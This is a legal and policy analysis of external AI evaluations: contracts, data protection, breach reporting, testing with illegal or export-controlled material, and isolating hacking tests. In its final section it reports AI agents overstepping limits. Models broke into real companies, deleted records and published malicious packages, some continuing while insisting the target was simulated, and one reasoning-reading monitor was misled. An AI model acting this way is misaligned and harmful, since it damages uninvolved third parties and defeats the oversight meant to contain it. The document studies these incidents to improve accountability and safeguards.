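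Trade-secret law permits some ways of learning a secret, so a developer that wants to rule them out needs a contract. US trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, and the EU directive allows people to learn a secret by testing a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty not to. If a developer doesn't want an evaluator to work out a model's size from its word probabilities, the agreement should prohibit this. But no agreement can remove the immunity that US federal law gives to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

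### Technical protections and their cost in rigor

**No logging.** The developer promises not to store the evaluator's prompts or the model's answers. Some developers offer "zero data retention" to business customers, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators get the same terms or could verify that the developer follows them. For this reason, the organizers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off the company's servers.

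An evaluator can add a canary string, a unique piece of text that marks a file for exclusion from training. If a later model can complete the string, it was probably trained on the file. But this only works if nobody removes the string.

If the developer keeps no logs, there is also no second set of records to check the evaluator's against. If an agent escapes, the evaluator's logs may be the only full account of what happened. As a compromise, the developer could log the time and volume of requests and the outside addresses that agents contact, but not the text of the prompts.

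A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip, designed so that even the computer's operator can't read the data inside. In principle, a developer can load its model and an evaluator can load its test questions without either seeing the other's material. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the nonprofit OpenMined has built systems for private testing and used them with UK AISI. Bucknall and colleagues discuss an early demonstration of enclaves that could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Enclaves suit a fixed list of questions better than red teaming, in which testers have to read each answer before deciding what to try next.

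**On-site review.** The evaluator works at the developer's offices on the developer's computers, which can prevent copying. The evaluator can study sensitive material closely, but has limited time and usually a limited choice of tools. If the transcripts can't leave the building, the evaluator may be unable to recheck its findings when someone challenges them. The agreement could require the developer to keep the transcripts and let the evaluator return to consult them.

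Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' material and confirms what each needs to know. This could allow deeper testing than an enclave does today, but both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and the developer would have to give up some control.

### Personal data that an evaluation can touch

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. These roles depend on what each organization actually does, so a contract that calls an evaluator a processor does not settle the matter. The roles and rules differ for the three main kinds of data:

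| Data | Controller and processor | Likely legal basis | Retention | Consent and ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User conversations used as test material | The developer is usually the controller. The evaluator is a processor if it follows the developer's instructions, and a controller if it decides what to study and why. | Legitimate interests, if the new use is compatible with the original purpose | Until the evaluator has checked its results | Ordinary data may not need consent; sensitive data often need explicit consent |
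| Participants in studies of whether a model helps novices | The evaluator is the controller, jointly with the developer if they design the study together. A recruitment firm may be a processor. | Consent or legitimate interests; for a government institute, usually a public task | Names until payment and follow-up end; coded results for longer | Informed consent to take part; ethics review if the funder, institution or national law requires it |
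| Records an agent collects by accident | The outside company controls the originals. Whoever decides what happens to the copies probably becomes their controller. | Probably none for taking them; legitimate interests for securing them, reporting the incident and handling claims | Only as long as those tasks require | The people concerned have agreed to nothing |

Relying on legitimate interests requires a real interest, a need for the data, and a judgment that people's rights do not outweigh that interest.

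#### User conversations

UK AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations with novices so that tests reflect how they ask for help. These conversations can reveal someone's health, religion or sex life, which the GDPR treats as sensitive. Deleting the name is often not enough to make a user anonymous, because someone who describes an unusual job in a small town may still be identifiable. If the evaluator only needs to know how novices phrase their requests, it can write new prompts in the same style.

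The developer is often only a data processor for its business customers' conversations, in which case it needs the customers' permission before using those conversations for its own tests.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that pseudonymized data, in which codes replace identifying details, are not always personal data for a recipient that can't reasonably identify anyone. An evaluator might therefore have no GDPR duties for well-pseudonymized conversations, while the developer that holds the key to the codes still does. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymization.

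#### Human participants

Consent to join a study is separate from consent as a legal basis for using personal data. A participant can agree to spend a day troubleshooting a laboratory task with a chatbot while the evaluator relies on legitimate interests to process the results. If the evaluator relies on consent and a participant drops out, it must stop using that person's data and usually delete them, which can bias the comparison if weaker participants leave more often. The GDPR allows an exception to deletion where it would seriously impair the research. Consent is also doubtful when a developer recruits its own employees, because they may not feel free to refuse.

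The US federal regulations known as the Common Rule generally require ethics review and informed consent for nonexempt human-subjects research that federal agencies conduct or fund. A privately funded evaluator is usually not covered, although a university partner may insist on review. Review is worthwhile even when the law doesn't require it. UK AISI says that tasks in studies with human participants must be harmless but still give insight into misuse, and an outside board can check that balance. The consent form should tell participants whether the developer will see their conversations. The names of novices who did well on a weapons-related task need especially strong protection.

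#### Transfers abroad

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data from the EU to countries such as the United States. Letting someone at another company in California read a transcript stored in Berlin normally counts as a transfer. American companies can receive data by joining the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the European Commission approved in 2023, but many nonprofits aren't eligible and usually need the Commission's standard contractual clauses and an assessment of whether US law undermines them. It is often simpler to remove the personal data before sharing the transcript.

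### Who must report the 300 copied records

The answer to this part of the invented example depends on where the parties are. Suppose the evaluator is in Germany, the developer is in California, and the outside company rents cars from an office in Ireland but also does business in California. The 300 records contain the names and unencrypted driver's license numbers of 240 customers who live in the EU and 60 who live in California. As before, the agent copies the records on day 9, and the evaluator notices on day 11. The evaluator sends the company clear evidence at noon on day 12.

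| Who notifies | Whom | Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | Noon on day 15, 72 hours after the company became aware |
| Company | All 300 customers | GDPR, if the risk to them is high | "Without undue delay" |
| Company | The 60 customers in California | California Civil Code, section 1798.82 | Day 42, 30 days after the company learned of the breach, with limited exceptions |
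| Company | California attorney general | Same section | No notice needed, because the breach affects no more than 500 Californians |

The GDPR covers all 300 customers because the company's office is in the EU. The company could argue that the risk to customers is low, since it knows who has the records and the evaluator is cooperating. This might justify not notifying the 240 customers in the EU. California's rule has no exception for low risk, so the 60 Californians must get a notice anyway.

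The company's 72 hours start when the company, rather than the evaluator, becomes aware of the breach. The GDPR requires a processor to alert its controller promptly, but the evaluator was never the company's processor, and no GDPR rule expressly requires an accidental intruder to alert its victim. The evaluator should still alert the company immediately, because the customers can't protect themselves until they hear about the breach. The evaluator's agreement with the developer should let it contact the company without asking permission first.

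In the most serious of three incidents that Anthropic identified on July 24, 2026, a Claude model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic notified the affected organizations on July 27. The two it could contact had not detected the activity.

If the evaluator counts as a controller of the copies, it may also have to inform the people concerned. The GDPR generally requires this within a month when a controller did not get the data directly from them, unless informing them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Contacting 300 people is not obviously disproportionate, but the evaluator would have to open the records to do so. It could instead ask the company to include the information in the company's own notice.

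The EU deadline may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that companies report only high-risk breaches to regulators, and do so within 96 hours. That would give the car-rental company until noon on day 16, if it had to report. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), they also want longer deadlines and a change in which breaches companies must report, but no obligation has changed yet.

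### Deleting the records or preserving the evidence

The company will probably ask the evaluator to delete the records at once, and the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. But a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit in a US court must preserve relevant evidence. If it carelessly loses electronic evidence, a federal court can order steps to repair the harm to the other side. If it destroys the evidence to keep it from the other side, the court can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavorable to the party that destroyed it.

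OpenAI faced such demands after the Hugging Face break-in. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) asked it to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data, citing possible violations of data-privacy statutes. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request included any notes an agent had left for future versions of itself. Forkast reports that the letter warned of sanctions for failing to preserve records. The Alabama Attorney General's Office has also subpoenaed documents and data.

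Preserving everything can mean keeping an enormous amount of data. OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes, to find out what its agents had done, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026).

A US court may require a company to preserve data even when deleting it would better protect privacy. In 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep chatbot output that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. The court ended the general requirement later that year.

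The GDPR leaves some room for preservation, because its right to erasure does not apply to data needed for legal claims. But it accepts a "legal obligation" as a basis for processing data only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law, so a US preservation duty does not qualify. The German evaluator would have to rely on its legitimate interest in defending itself, keep only what it needs, and find a separate legal ground before sending the records to an American court.

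The evaluator can reduce the conflict by taking these steps:

1. Stop any automatic deletion and restrict access to the transcript, but don't browse the records.
2. Have an independent forensic firm make one encrypted copy and calculate its hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes.
3. Remove the records from all working systems, including the developer's, and keep a log of each removal.
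4. Ask the company, the developer and any authority that has demanded evidence to agree in writing on what must remain.
5. Delete the encrypted copy when nobody needs it any longer for a claim or an investigation.

The parties might agree to delete the copy sooner if the company saves a matching file and confirms the hash. The evaluator could then keep only the hash, the agent's commands and the server logs. But if the evaluator deletes everything on day 12 just because the company asks, it may later be unable to prove that the agent copied 300 records and not 3,000.

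## Testing with illegal, classified or export-controlled material

To test whether a model will refuse a request for forbidden material, a tester has to make the request. If the model complies, the tester holds that material. The developer's permission and a good confidentiality agreement don't solve this problem, because the restriction comes from the state.

The seriousness of the problem depends on the material. Child sexual abuse material is illegal for almost everyone to possess. Some information about nuclear weapons is restricted to people with a government clearance. Export-controlled technology is usually legal to possess, but showing it to a foreign colleague can require a license.

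### Child sexual abuse material in the United States

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly receive, distribute or possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and receiving it carries a minimum of five years in prison. The definition includes computer-generated images that look like photographs of a real child. A separate statute covers obscene images of children, including drawings, even if no real child exists. Neither law has an exemption for research.

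The closest thing to a protection is a narrow defense to a possession charge. It applies to someone who had fewer than three images, showed them to nobody except law enforcement, and promptly destroyed or reported them. A test can easily exceed that limit. If an image model's safeguards failed in 1% of attempts, 300 attempts would produce three illegal images on average.

A tester could argue that it hoped the model would refuse and so did not "knowingly" obtain anything. But if it kept the results after seeing them, a prosecutor could charge it with knowing possession. Prosecutors seem unlikely to charge a careful developer, but few company lawyers would approve a test on that basis.

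Some states, such as Arkansas, have exempted adversarial testing from their own laws. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that these exemptions do not protect testers from stricter federal laws.

### What developers test instead

The Tech Coalition, an industry group, advises in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* that tests should imitate how offenders really misuse models while staying within the law. Those two aims conflict, so developers use indirect tests:

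- **Stopping before the output.** The tester sends prompts to the filter and records whether it blocks them, but the image model never runs.
- **Testing lawful content.** The tester checks whether the model can produce adult nudity. A model that can't is less likely to be able to produce abuse imagery.
- **Checking the training data.** Software compares digital fingerprints of the training images with those of known abuse images, so nobody has to look at them. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used this kind of matching to find suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image models. A Canadian child-protection organization with the legal authority to view such material helped confirm the matches.

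Suppose a filter blocks 990 of 1,000 test prompts. The developer knows that 10 got through, but not whether the model would have refused them or produced something illegal. The developer also can't check whether a fix to the model itself worked.

Text is legally easier to test than images in the United States, because the federal definition of child pornography covers only visual material. Obscenity law can still apply to text.

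### The UK's authorized testing scheme

UK law has similar prohibitions. An existing defense covers anyone who needs to make an indecent image of a child to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but routine product testing may not qualify. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes companies as either "legally blocked" from testing or facing significant legal risk. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) (2025), a charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, made the same point about testers who inadvertently create criminal images.

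Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the Secretary of State create a defense for people the government has authorized to test technology. The testing must investigate whether the technology can create prohibited material, or whether someone made or adapted it for that purpose. The defense can also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

The Act does not limit authorization to particular kinds of organization. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as likely testers, and the memorandum adds government staff. But in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, UK AISI expects the government to authorize only "a small number of organisations", so an independent researcher is unlikely to be authorized.

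The government can attach conditions to an authorization, charge fees to recover its costs, and suspend or withdraw the authorization. It can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Home Office minister Lord Hanson promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). UK AISI says the safeguards will aim to prevent leaks, limit the testing and protect researchers' wellbeing.

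Section 111 has been in force since June 29, 2026, but only as a power to make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. As of December 2026, there was no sign that the government had made them. A tester has no new defense until the government makes the regulations and authorizes that tester.

The Act also creates an offense, punishable by up to five years in prison, of making, possessing or supplying an AI model made or adapted to produce child abuse images. As of August 2026, this offense had no start date. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) says the offense targets offenders who optimize models for abuse, not ordinary developers. Once the offense is in force, an evaluator will probably need authorization even to keep a copy of such a model.

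Since June 2026, it has also been a crime to make or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images of people. This may leave a gap in the scheme, because the offense is not on the Act's list of those the testing defense can cover. A tester who adapts a model to see whether it can produce such images would have to rely on other defenses, such as having taken all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent. The government can add the offense to the list by regulation.

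A UK authorization would not protect anyone from US law. If a tester in London ran the model on a server in Virginia, or shared the images with the developer's staff in California, American prosecutors could treat that as a federal crime. The regulations would work best for tests that stay entirely within the UK, which may be inconvenient for an American developer.

### Proposals in the United States

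Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, told Tech Policy Press that a narrow safe harbor for red teaming would be the federal government's most effective response. In an opinion piece summarized by Newser, she urged Congress to hold hearings after the scandal over sexualized images made with xAI's chatbot Grok.

The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a "comfort letter" that protects red teaming. Like the department's 2022 policy on security research, the letter would bind only federal prosecutors.

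The closest bill in Congress, the PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim, aims to remove child sexual abuse images from training data. It would give legal protection to companies that follow new guidelines and act in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. That would help developers screen their data but would not let them test what the finished model can produce. The bill went to a Senate committee in July 2025, according to LegiList, and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

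### Classified information and Restricted Data

The US government classifies information when its disclosure could damage national security. Under a 2009 executive order, it can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. An evaluator that writes its own questions from published textbooks therefore isn't handling classified information in the ordinary sense.

Information about nuclear weapons is an exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The category excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because nobody has to mark it as secret first. Taken literally, the definition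 includes facts that a private physicist works out independently.

The courts have never settled whether the government can block publication of nuclear weapons information drawn from unclassified sources. In 1979, the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

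If an AI model combined public facts into an accurate detail about a weapon that was still secret, the government could argue that the output was Restricted Data and that the evaluator's transcript now contained it. The evaluator could reply that Congress did not mean to cover the output of a model that had never been given secret information, and that the First Amendment limits the Restricted Data rule anyway. Criminal liability usually requires more than possession. For example, someone who communicates Restricted Data can face up to 10 years in prison if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or to benefit a foreign country.

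The evaluator also has trouble marking the answers. If the model gives a detailed reply to a question about weapon design, a physicist without a security clearance may not know whether the reply is right. One with a clearance may know, but can't tell uncleared colleagues, because confirming a secret discloses it. An uncleared team can safely report only that the model answered instead of refusing.

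An evaluator normally needs a government agency to sponsor it for a security clearance, and each person also needs a job-related reason to see the particular information. A firm with foreign owners faces additional checks.

### How Anthropic and the NNSA divided the work

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear weapons. It began working with Anthropic in April 2024, and they divided the work so that each side did what it lawfully could:

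1. Anthropic provided versions of its Claude models in a government environment approved for top-secret work.
2. NNSA specialists asked the questions there and judged the answers.
3. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones, such as questions about nuclear power or medicine. NNSA prepared the list so that it could share it with Anthropic's technical staff.
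4. Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations and build a classifier, which is a program that sorts conversations into categories.
5. NNSA gave feedback on the classifier, and Anthropic began using it on real conversations with Claude.

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught about 95% of the weapons-related questions in a preliminary test, with no false alarms. The test used a few hundred artificial prompts, so it gives only limited evidence of how the classifier would perform against someone trying to evade it.

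Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, questioned the project in *Wired* in October 2025. She argued that if a model had never been trained on sensitive nuclear data, its failure to reveal secrets would not show that NNSA's questions were thorough. This is a fair criticism of using the questions to test later, more capable models, but a lack of dangerous knowledge in the model NNSA tested would still be reassuring.

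Outsiders can't settle the dispute because they can't see the questions or the answers. They have to trust NNSA, which helped design the safeguard, although it did not build the model.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The United States has no "born secret" category for biology or chemistry. Much of the relevant science is public, and the main criminal laws prohibit developing or possessing biological or chemical weapons, or helping others to do so. An evaluator that asks a model about pathogens for a safety test does not normally commit a crime by reading the answer. The evaluator may still need government help to judge whether the answer is dangerous, because some of the best evidence about past weapons programs is classified.

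UK law is stricter about possession. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. A reasonable excuse is a defense, and the Act lists academic research as an example. A commercial evaluator's test may not count as academic research, so the evaluator should record the test's purpose in advance.

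### When showing a transcript is an export

The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations restrict the sharing of certain unclassified technology that has both military and civilian uses, including some information about how to produce pathogens, chemical-weapons ingredients and software for breaking into computers. The regulations cover only the information needed to achieve what they restrict, not general knowledge.

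Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Letting a colleague read it on a screen can be enough. Suppose an evaluator in Boston has a transcript that contains controlled technology:

| Who reads the transcript | Does this count as an export? |
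|---|---|
| A US citizen in Boston | No |
| A Brazilian citizen in Boston with a green card | No, because US permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule |
| A Brazilian citizen in Boston on a work visa | Yes, to Brazil |
| A US citizen who downloads it in London | Yes, to the UK, though an exception may apply |

Whether an export needs a license depends on the technology, the country and the purpose. The evaluator has to find out before it shares the transcript, and it can owe civil penalties even for an honest mistake. Willful violations can lead to 20 years in prison.

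The International Traffic in Arms Regulations set stricter rules for military technology and take into account every country where anyone receiving it has held citizenship. The Department of Energy separately controls some unclassified nuclear technology.

The UK and the EU mainly control technology that leaves their territory, so an evaluator in London can usually show a transcript to a foreign colleague in the same office, with exceptions for weapons of mass destruction. An international team may therefore find it easier to keep sensitive transcripts in one country and share only scores with members elsewhere. If the transcripts are in the United States, the team should check each reader's immigration status, but only as far as the export rules require, because US law restricts discrimination by citizenship.

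### Export rules and published results

With a few exceptions, the Commerce Department's export controls don't cover published information, so a model's answer that merely repeats a public paper is not controlled. An answer that combines public facts into something new may be controlled, and the evaluator may not be able to tell which kind of answer the model gave.

The rules also exclude drafts that authors share with coauthors and reviewers in order to publish them. But if an evaluator puts dangerous details in a confidential annex instead of its public report, the exclusion doesn't cover the annex, because the evaluator doesn't intend to publish it. Withholding the details to make the public safer therefore makes it legally harder to discuss them with foreign colleagues.

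Another exclusion covers "fundamental research", meaning scientific work whose results the researchers normally publish and are free to share. A sponsor can review the report to remove its own proprietary information without affecting this exclusion. But if the contract lets the developer block the evaluator's conclusions, the evaluator might lose the exclusion and some of its independence. The exclusion doesn't cover controlled technology that the developer supplies for the research.

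### If a test produces restricted material

The evaluator should decide what to do before the test, because an ordinary response, such as emailing a screenshot to the legal department, can create another offense. The plan could follow these steps:

1. Stop the test and restrict access to the output, without copying or forwarding it.
2. Describe the problem to a lawyer in general terms, without attaching the material.
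3. For suspected CSAM in the United States, report it. Online service providers must report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and preserve the reported material for a year. An evaluator that isn't a provider should ask law enforcement what to do with it.
4. For suspected Restricted Data, ask the Department of Energy how to store it and who may review it.
5. For suspected export-controlled technology, find out who has already seen the output, and limit access until a specialist has classified it.

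### Comparing three solutions

| Solution | Legal certainty | Coverage | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory authorization, such as the UK scheme | High for authorized testers who follow the conditions, but only in that country | Can include direct tests of the material itself | Moderate. Charities and other outsiders can take part, but the government chooses them. |
| Testing inside government | High for authorized officials and cleared staff | Can include classified questions, but only on models that the developer provides or the law makes available | Independent of the developer, but not of politics. The public usually can't check the results. |
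| Indirect tests | Moderate to high, if the test can't produce restricted material | Limited, because the tester has to infer what the model would do | Potentially high, since evaluators and researchers can often run them without special permission |

A government's ability to test AI models can depend on its relations with other countries. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* relayed a *Telegraph* report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give UK AISI new models before release, and had then reversed its position. UK AISI had the same specialists and legal powers throughout, but it still needed access to the models to test them.

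Statutory authorization seems the best solution for CSAM. The material is illegal no matter who judges it, and groups like the IWF already have the expertise, so a law can let them use that expertise without moving the work into government. Testing is voluntary under the UK scheme, but a law could require it. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, argued that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. A mandatory scheme would need enough authorized testers to avoid long delays, which would be difficult if the law authorized only a few organizations.

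Government specialists have to do at least part of the testing related to nuclear weapons, because authorizing more outsiders would spread the secrets that the law protects. Private evaluators can still test whether a model refuses questions about nuclear weapons and how easily someone can get around its filters. For biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, a mixed team can lawfully do most of the testing if it controls access to the few transcripts that might contain restricted technology.

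## Keeping a test away from other people's systems

A developer and an evaluator can't authorize an attack on a stranger's server, so they have to keep an agent's hacking test away from other people's systems. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into outside systems during evaluations run by the same company, Irregular.

Six precautions reduce this risk: a written list of the systems in scope, permission from their owners, a network barrier that someone has checked, live monitoring, a named person who can stop the run, and a plan for notifying anyone affected. Each also leaves a record, and if an outside company later sues for negligence, those records will be much of the evidence on whether the evaluator and developer took reasonable care.

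### The four Anthropic incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on July 21, 2026, Anthropic began looking for others on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. It notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious.

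| Model | What it did outside the test | How it behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Attacked after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took a company's credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and entered a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
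| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In every case, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, although the connection was open. Anthropic's July account did not mention the deleted records. The deletion could increase a claim, because the company that lost the records may have had to pay to restore them.

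Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well the models act as their developer intends). It withdrew much of that account on September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now attributes the models' conduct partly to reasoning biased toward the conclusion that the internet was simulated, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

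To test this, Anthropic's researchers changed the evidence in the transcripts and restarted the models from points within them. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers gave it stronger evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal model, which had stopped by itself in the real incident, continued in most of the reruns.

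These experiments could matter in court, because a claimant in negligence has to show that a missing precaution would have prevented the harm. The Opus 4.7 result suggests that clear limits in the prompt might have kept that model from attacking the company whose records it deleted, but the same limits might not have stopped Mythos 5. Anthropic also says it had reported milder forms of both behaviors in earlier models, so a claimant could argue that Anthropic knew it couldn't rely on a model's restraint.

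### Who had to check the connection

Anthropic attributes the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and calls the problem a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the internet access as unintentional. But Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites a source who said that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures for evaluations that typically had internet access.

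If the parties had agreed on a closed network, whoever set it up wrongly probably broke the agreement. If they had never settled whether the network would be closed, both may be at fault for not asking. Courts in England and in US states look at what a reasonable person would have understood from the parties' words and conduct, so private assumptions would count for little. The best evidence would be the parties' emails, the task description and the configuration files.

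Neither company has said publicly which of them was supposed to check the connection. That could determine how they divide the cost, but a misunderstanding between them is no defense to claims by the companies that the models attacked. A court could find both of them negligent, each for its own part.

Irregular built the environment, so it was best placed to find the open connection. It also chose the fictional company name that matched a real domain in the Opus 4.7 incident. Irregular says its initial review missed the match because the domain was not widely known, and it separately warns that people can register matching domains after a test has been designed. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, argued that these explanations point to different causes. A simple lookup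 should have found the domain if it already existed, but if someone registered it later, Irregular needed to repeat the lookup before each round of tests.

An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by registering the fictional company's domain, which usually costs a few dollars a year. The evaluator could also use a domain ending such as ".test", which internet standards have reserved since 1999 so that nobody can register it, but that ending might reveal to the model that it is in a test.

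Anthropic supplied models without their usual filters and told the models they had no internet access. A reasonable developer would have checked this, or asked for proof, before stating it in the prompt. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but the words "as if" make this a weak basis for claiming that it has admitted liability.

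The cost of a check also matters. Under a formula that the US judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example makes 2,000 independent runs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a break-in if the connection is open. An open connection would then lead to at least one break-in with a probability of 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. If there is a 1% chance that the connection is open and a break-in would cause a $3 million loss, the expected loss is about $5,400. An engineer paid $150 an hour could spend two hours trying to reach the internet from inside the environment for $300.

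Courts rarely calculate this so precisely, and English courts weigh similar factors without the formula. Still, skipping the check seems hard to defend as reasonable. Irregular says it typically turns evaluations around in 48 to 72 hours, which may explain a missed check but would not excuse it. A developer that insisted on a deadline that short might share the blame.

Showing that other evaluators skipped the same check would not be a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radio receivers, even though such radios were not yet standard equipment.

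### The same problem at other developers

OpenAI reported that one of its models had exploited a real website after a configuration error in Irregular's environment. The test's fictional target also shared its name with a real domain. Meta said on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing partner's error gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Sabin reports that Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real.

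Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. In August, it said it had timed its report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet confirmed its incidents.

The January incident suggests that the later ones were avoidable. Someone who had read its transcript promptly could have raised the alarm about three months before the next known Anthropic incident, in April. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the party that caused the incident held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an outside event. Once OpenAI and Anthropic had published their accounts, a careful evaluator would have searched its own records. METR (2026) had completed an initial scan by the end of August and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties in its evaluations.

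### What each precaution would prove

| Precaution | Record to keep | What it would help prove |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope | A dated list of targets, permitted actions and off-limits systems, which both parties sign | The testers did not intend the agent to attack anything else |
| Owners' permission | Written consent from whoever controls each target | The agent had authorization to access those systems |
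| Checked isolation | The result and time of each connection test, with the name of the person who ran it | The barrier worked when the run began |
| Live monitoring | Network logs and alerts, with times | Someone was watching, and when they first knew of a problem |
| A person who can stop the run | A duty schedule and a log of any order to stop | The testers acted promptly once they knew |
| Notification plan | A contact list and a copy of each notice | The affected company had an early chance to limit its losses |

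The evaluator should repeat the written scope in the agent's prompt. Irregular says its instructions gave the fictional target's name and internal addresses, while Anthropic says none of the four prompts specified which systems were in scope. Both can be true, because instructions can include a target's addresses without restricting the agent to them.

A prompt alone is not enough to keep a model within scope. Anthropic later tested its models on a simulated task that they could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. A scope document is therefore good evidence of what the testers intended but weaker evidence that they took enough care.

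Permission from the wrong party may not protect testers. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two employees of the security company Coalfire who had entered a county courthouse at night to test its security. The state's court administration had hired Coalfire, but the county owned the building and had not agreed to the test. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. An evaluator that rents servers from a cloud company for its test environment should likewise check that the company allows simulated attacks on them.

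The evaluator has to test the connection under the same network settings as the run. A successful test is weak evidence about a later run if someone changed the settings in between. The evaluator should therefore repeat the test before each batch of runs and save the settings with the result.

Irregular argues that monitoring these tests is difficult because the agents are supposed to attack things, so ordinary security tools raise many false alarms. This does make it hard to judge whether a particular action is malicious, but if the environment is supposed to be closed, the monitor can use a much simpler rule and raise an alarm at any outside connection.

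Network traffic is also better evidence than the model's own reasoning. New monitors that Anthropic tried, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The runs in the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, so someone alerted promptly might have had time to intervene.

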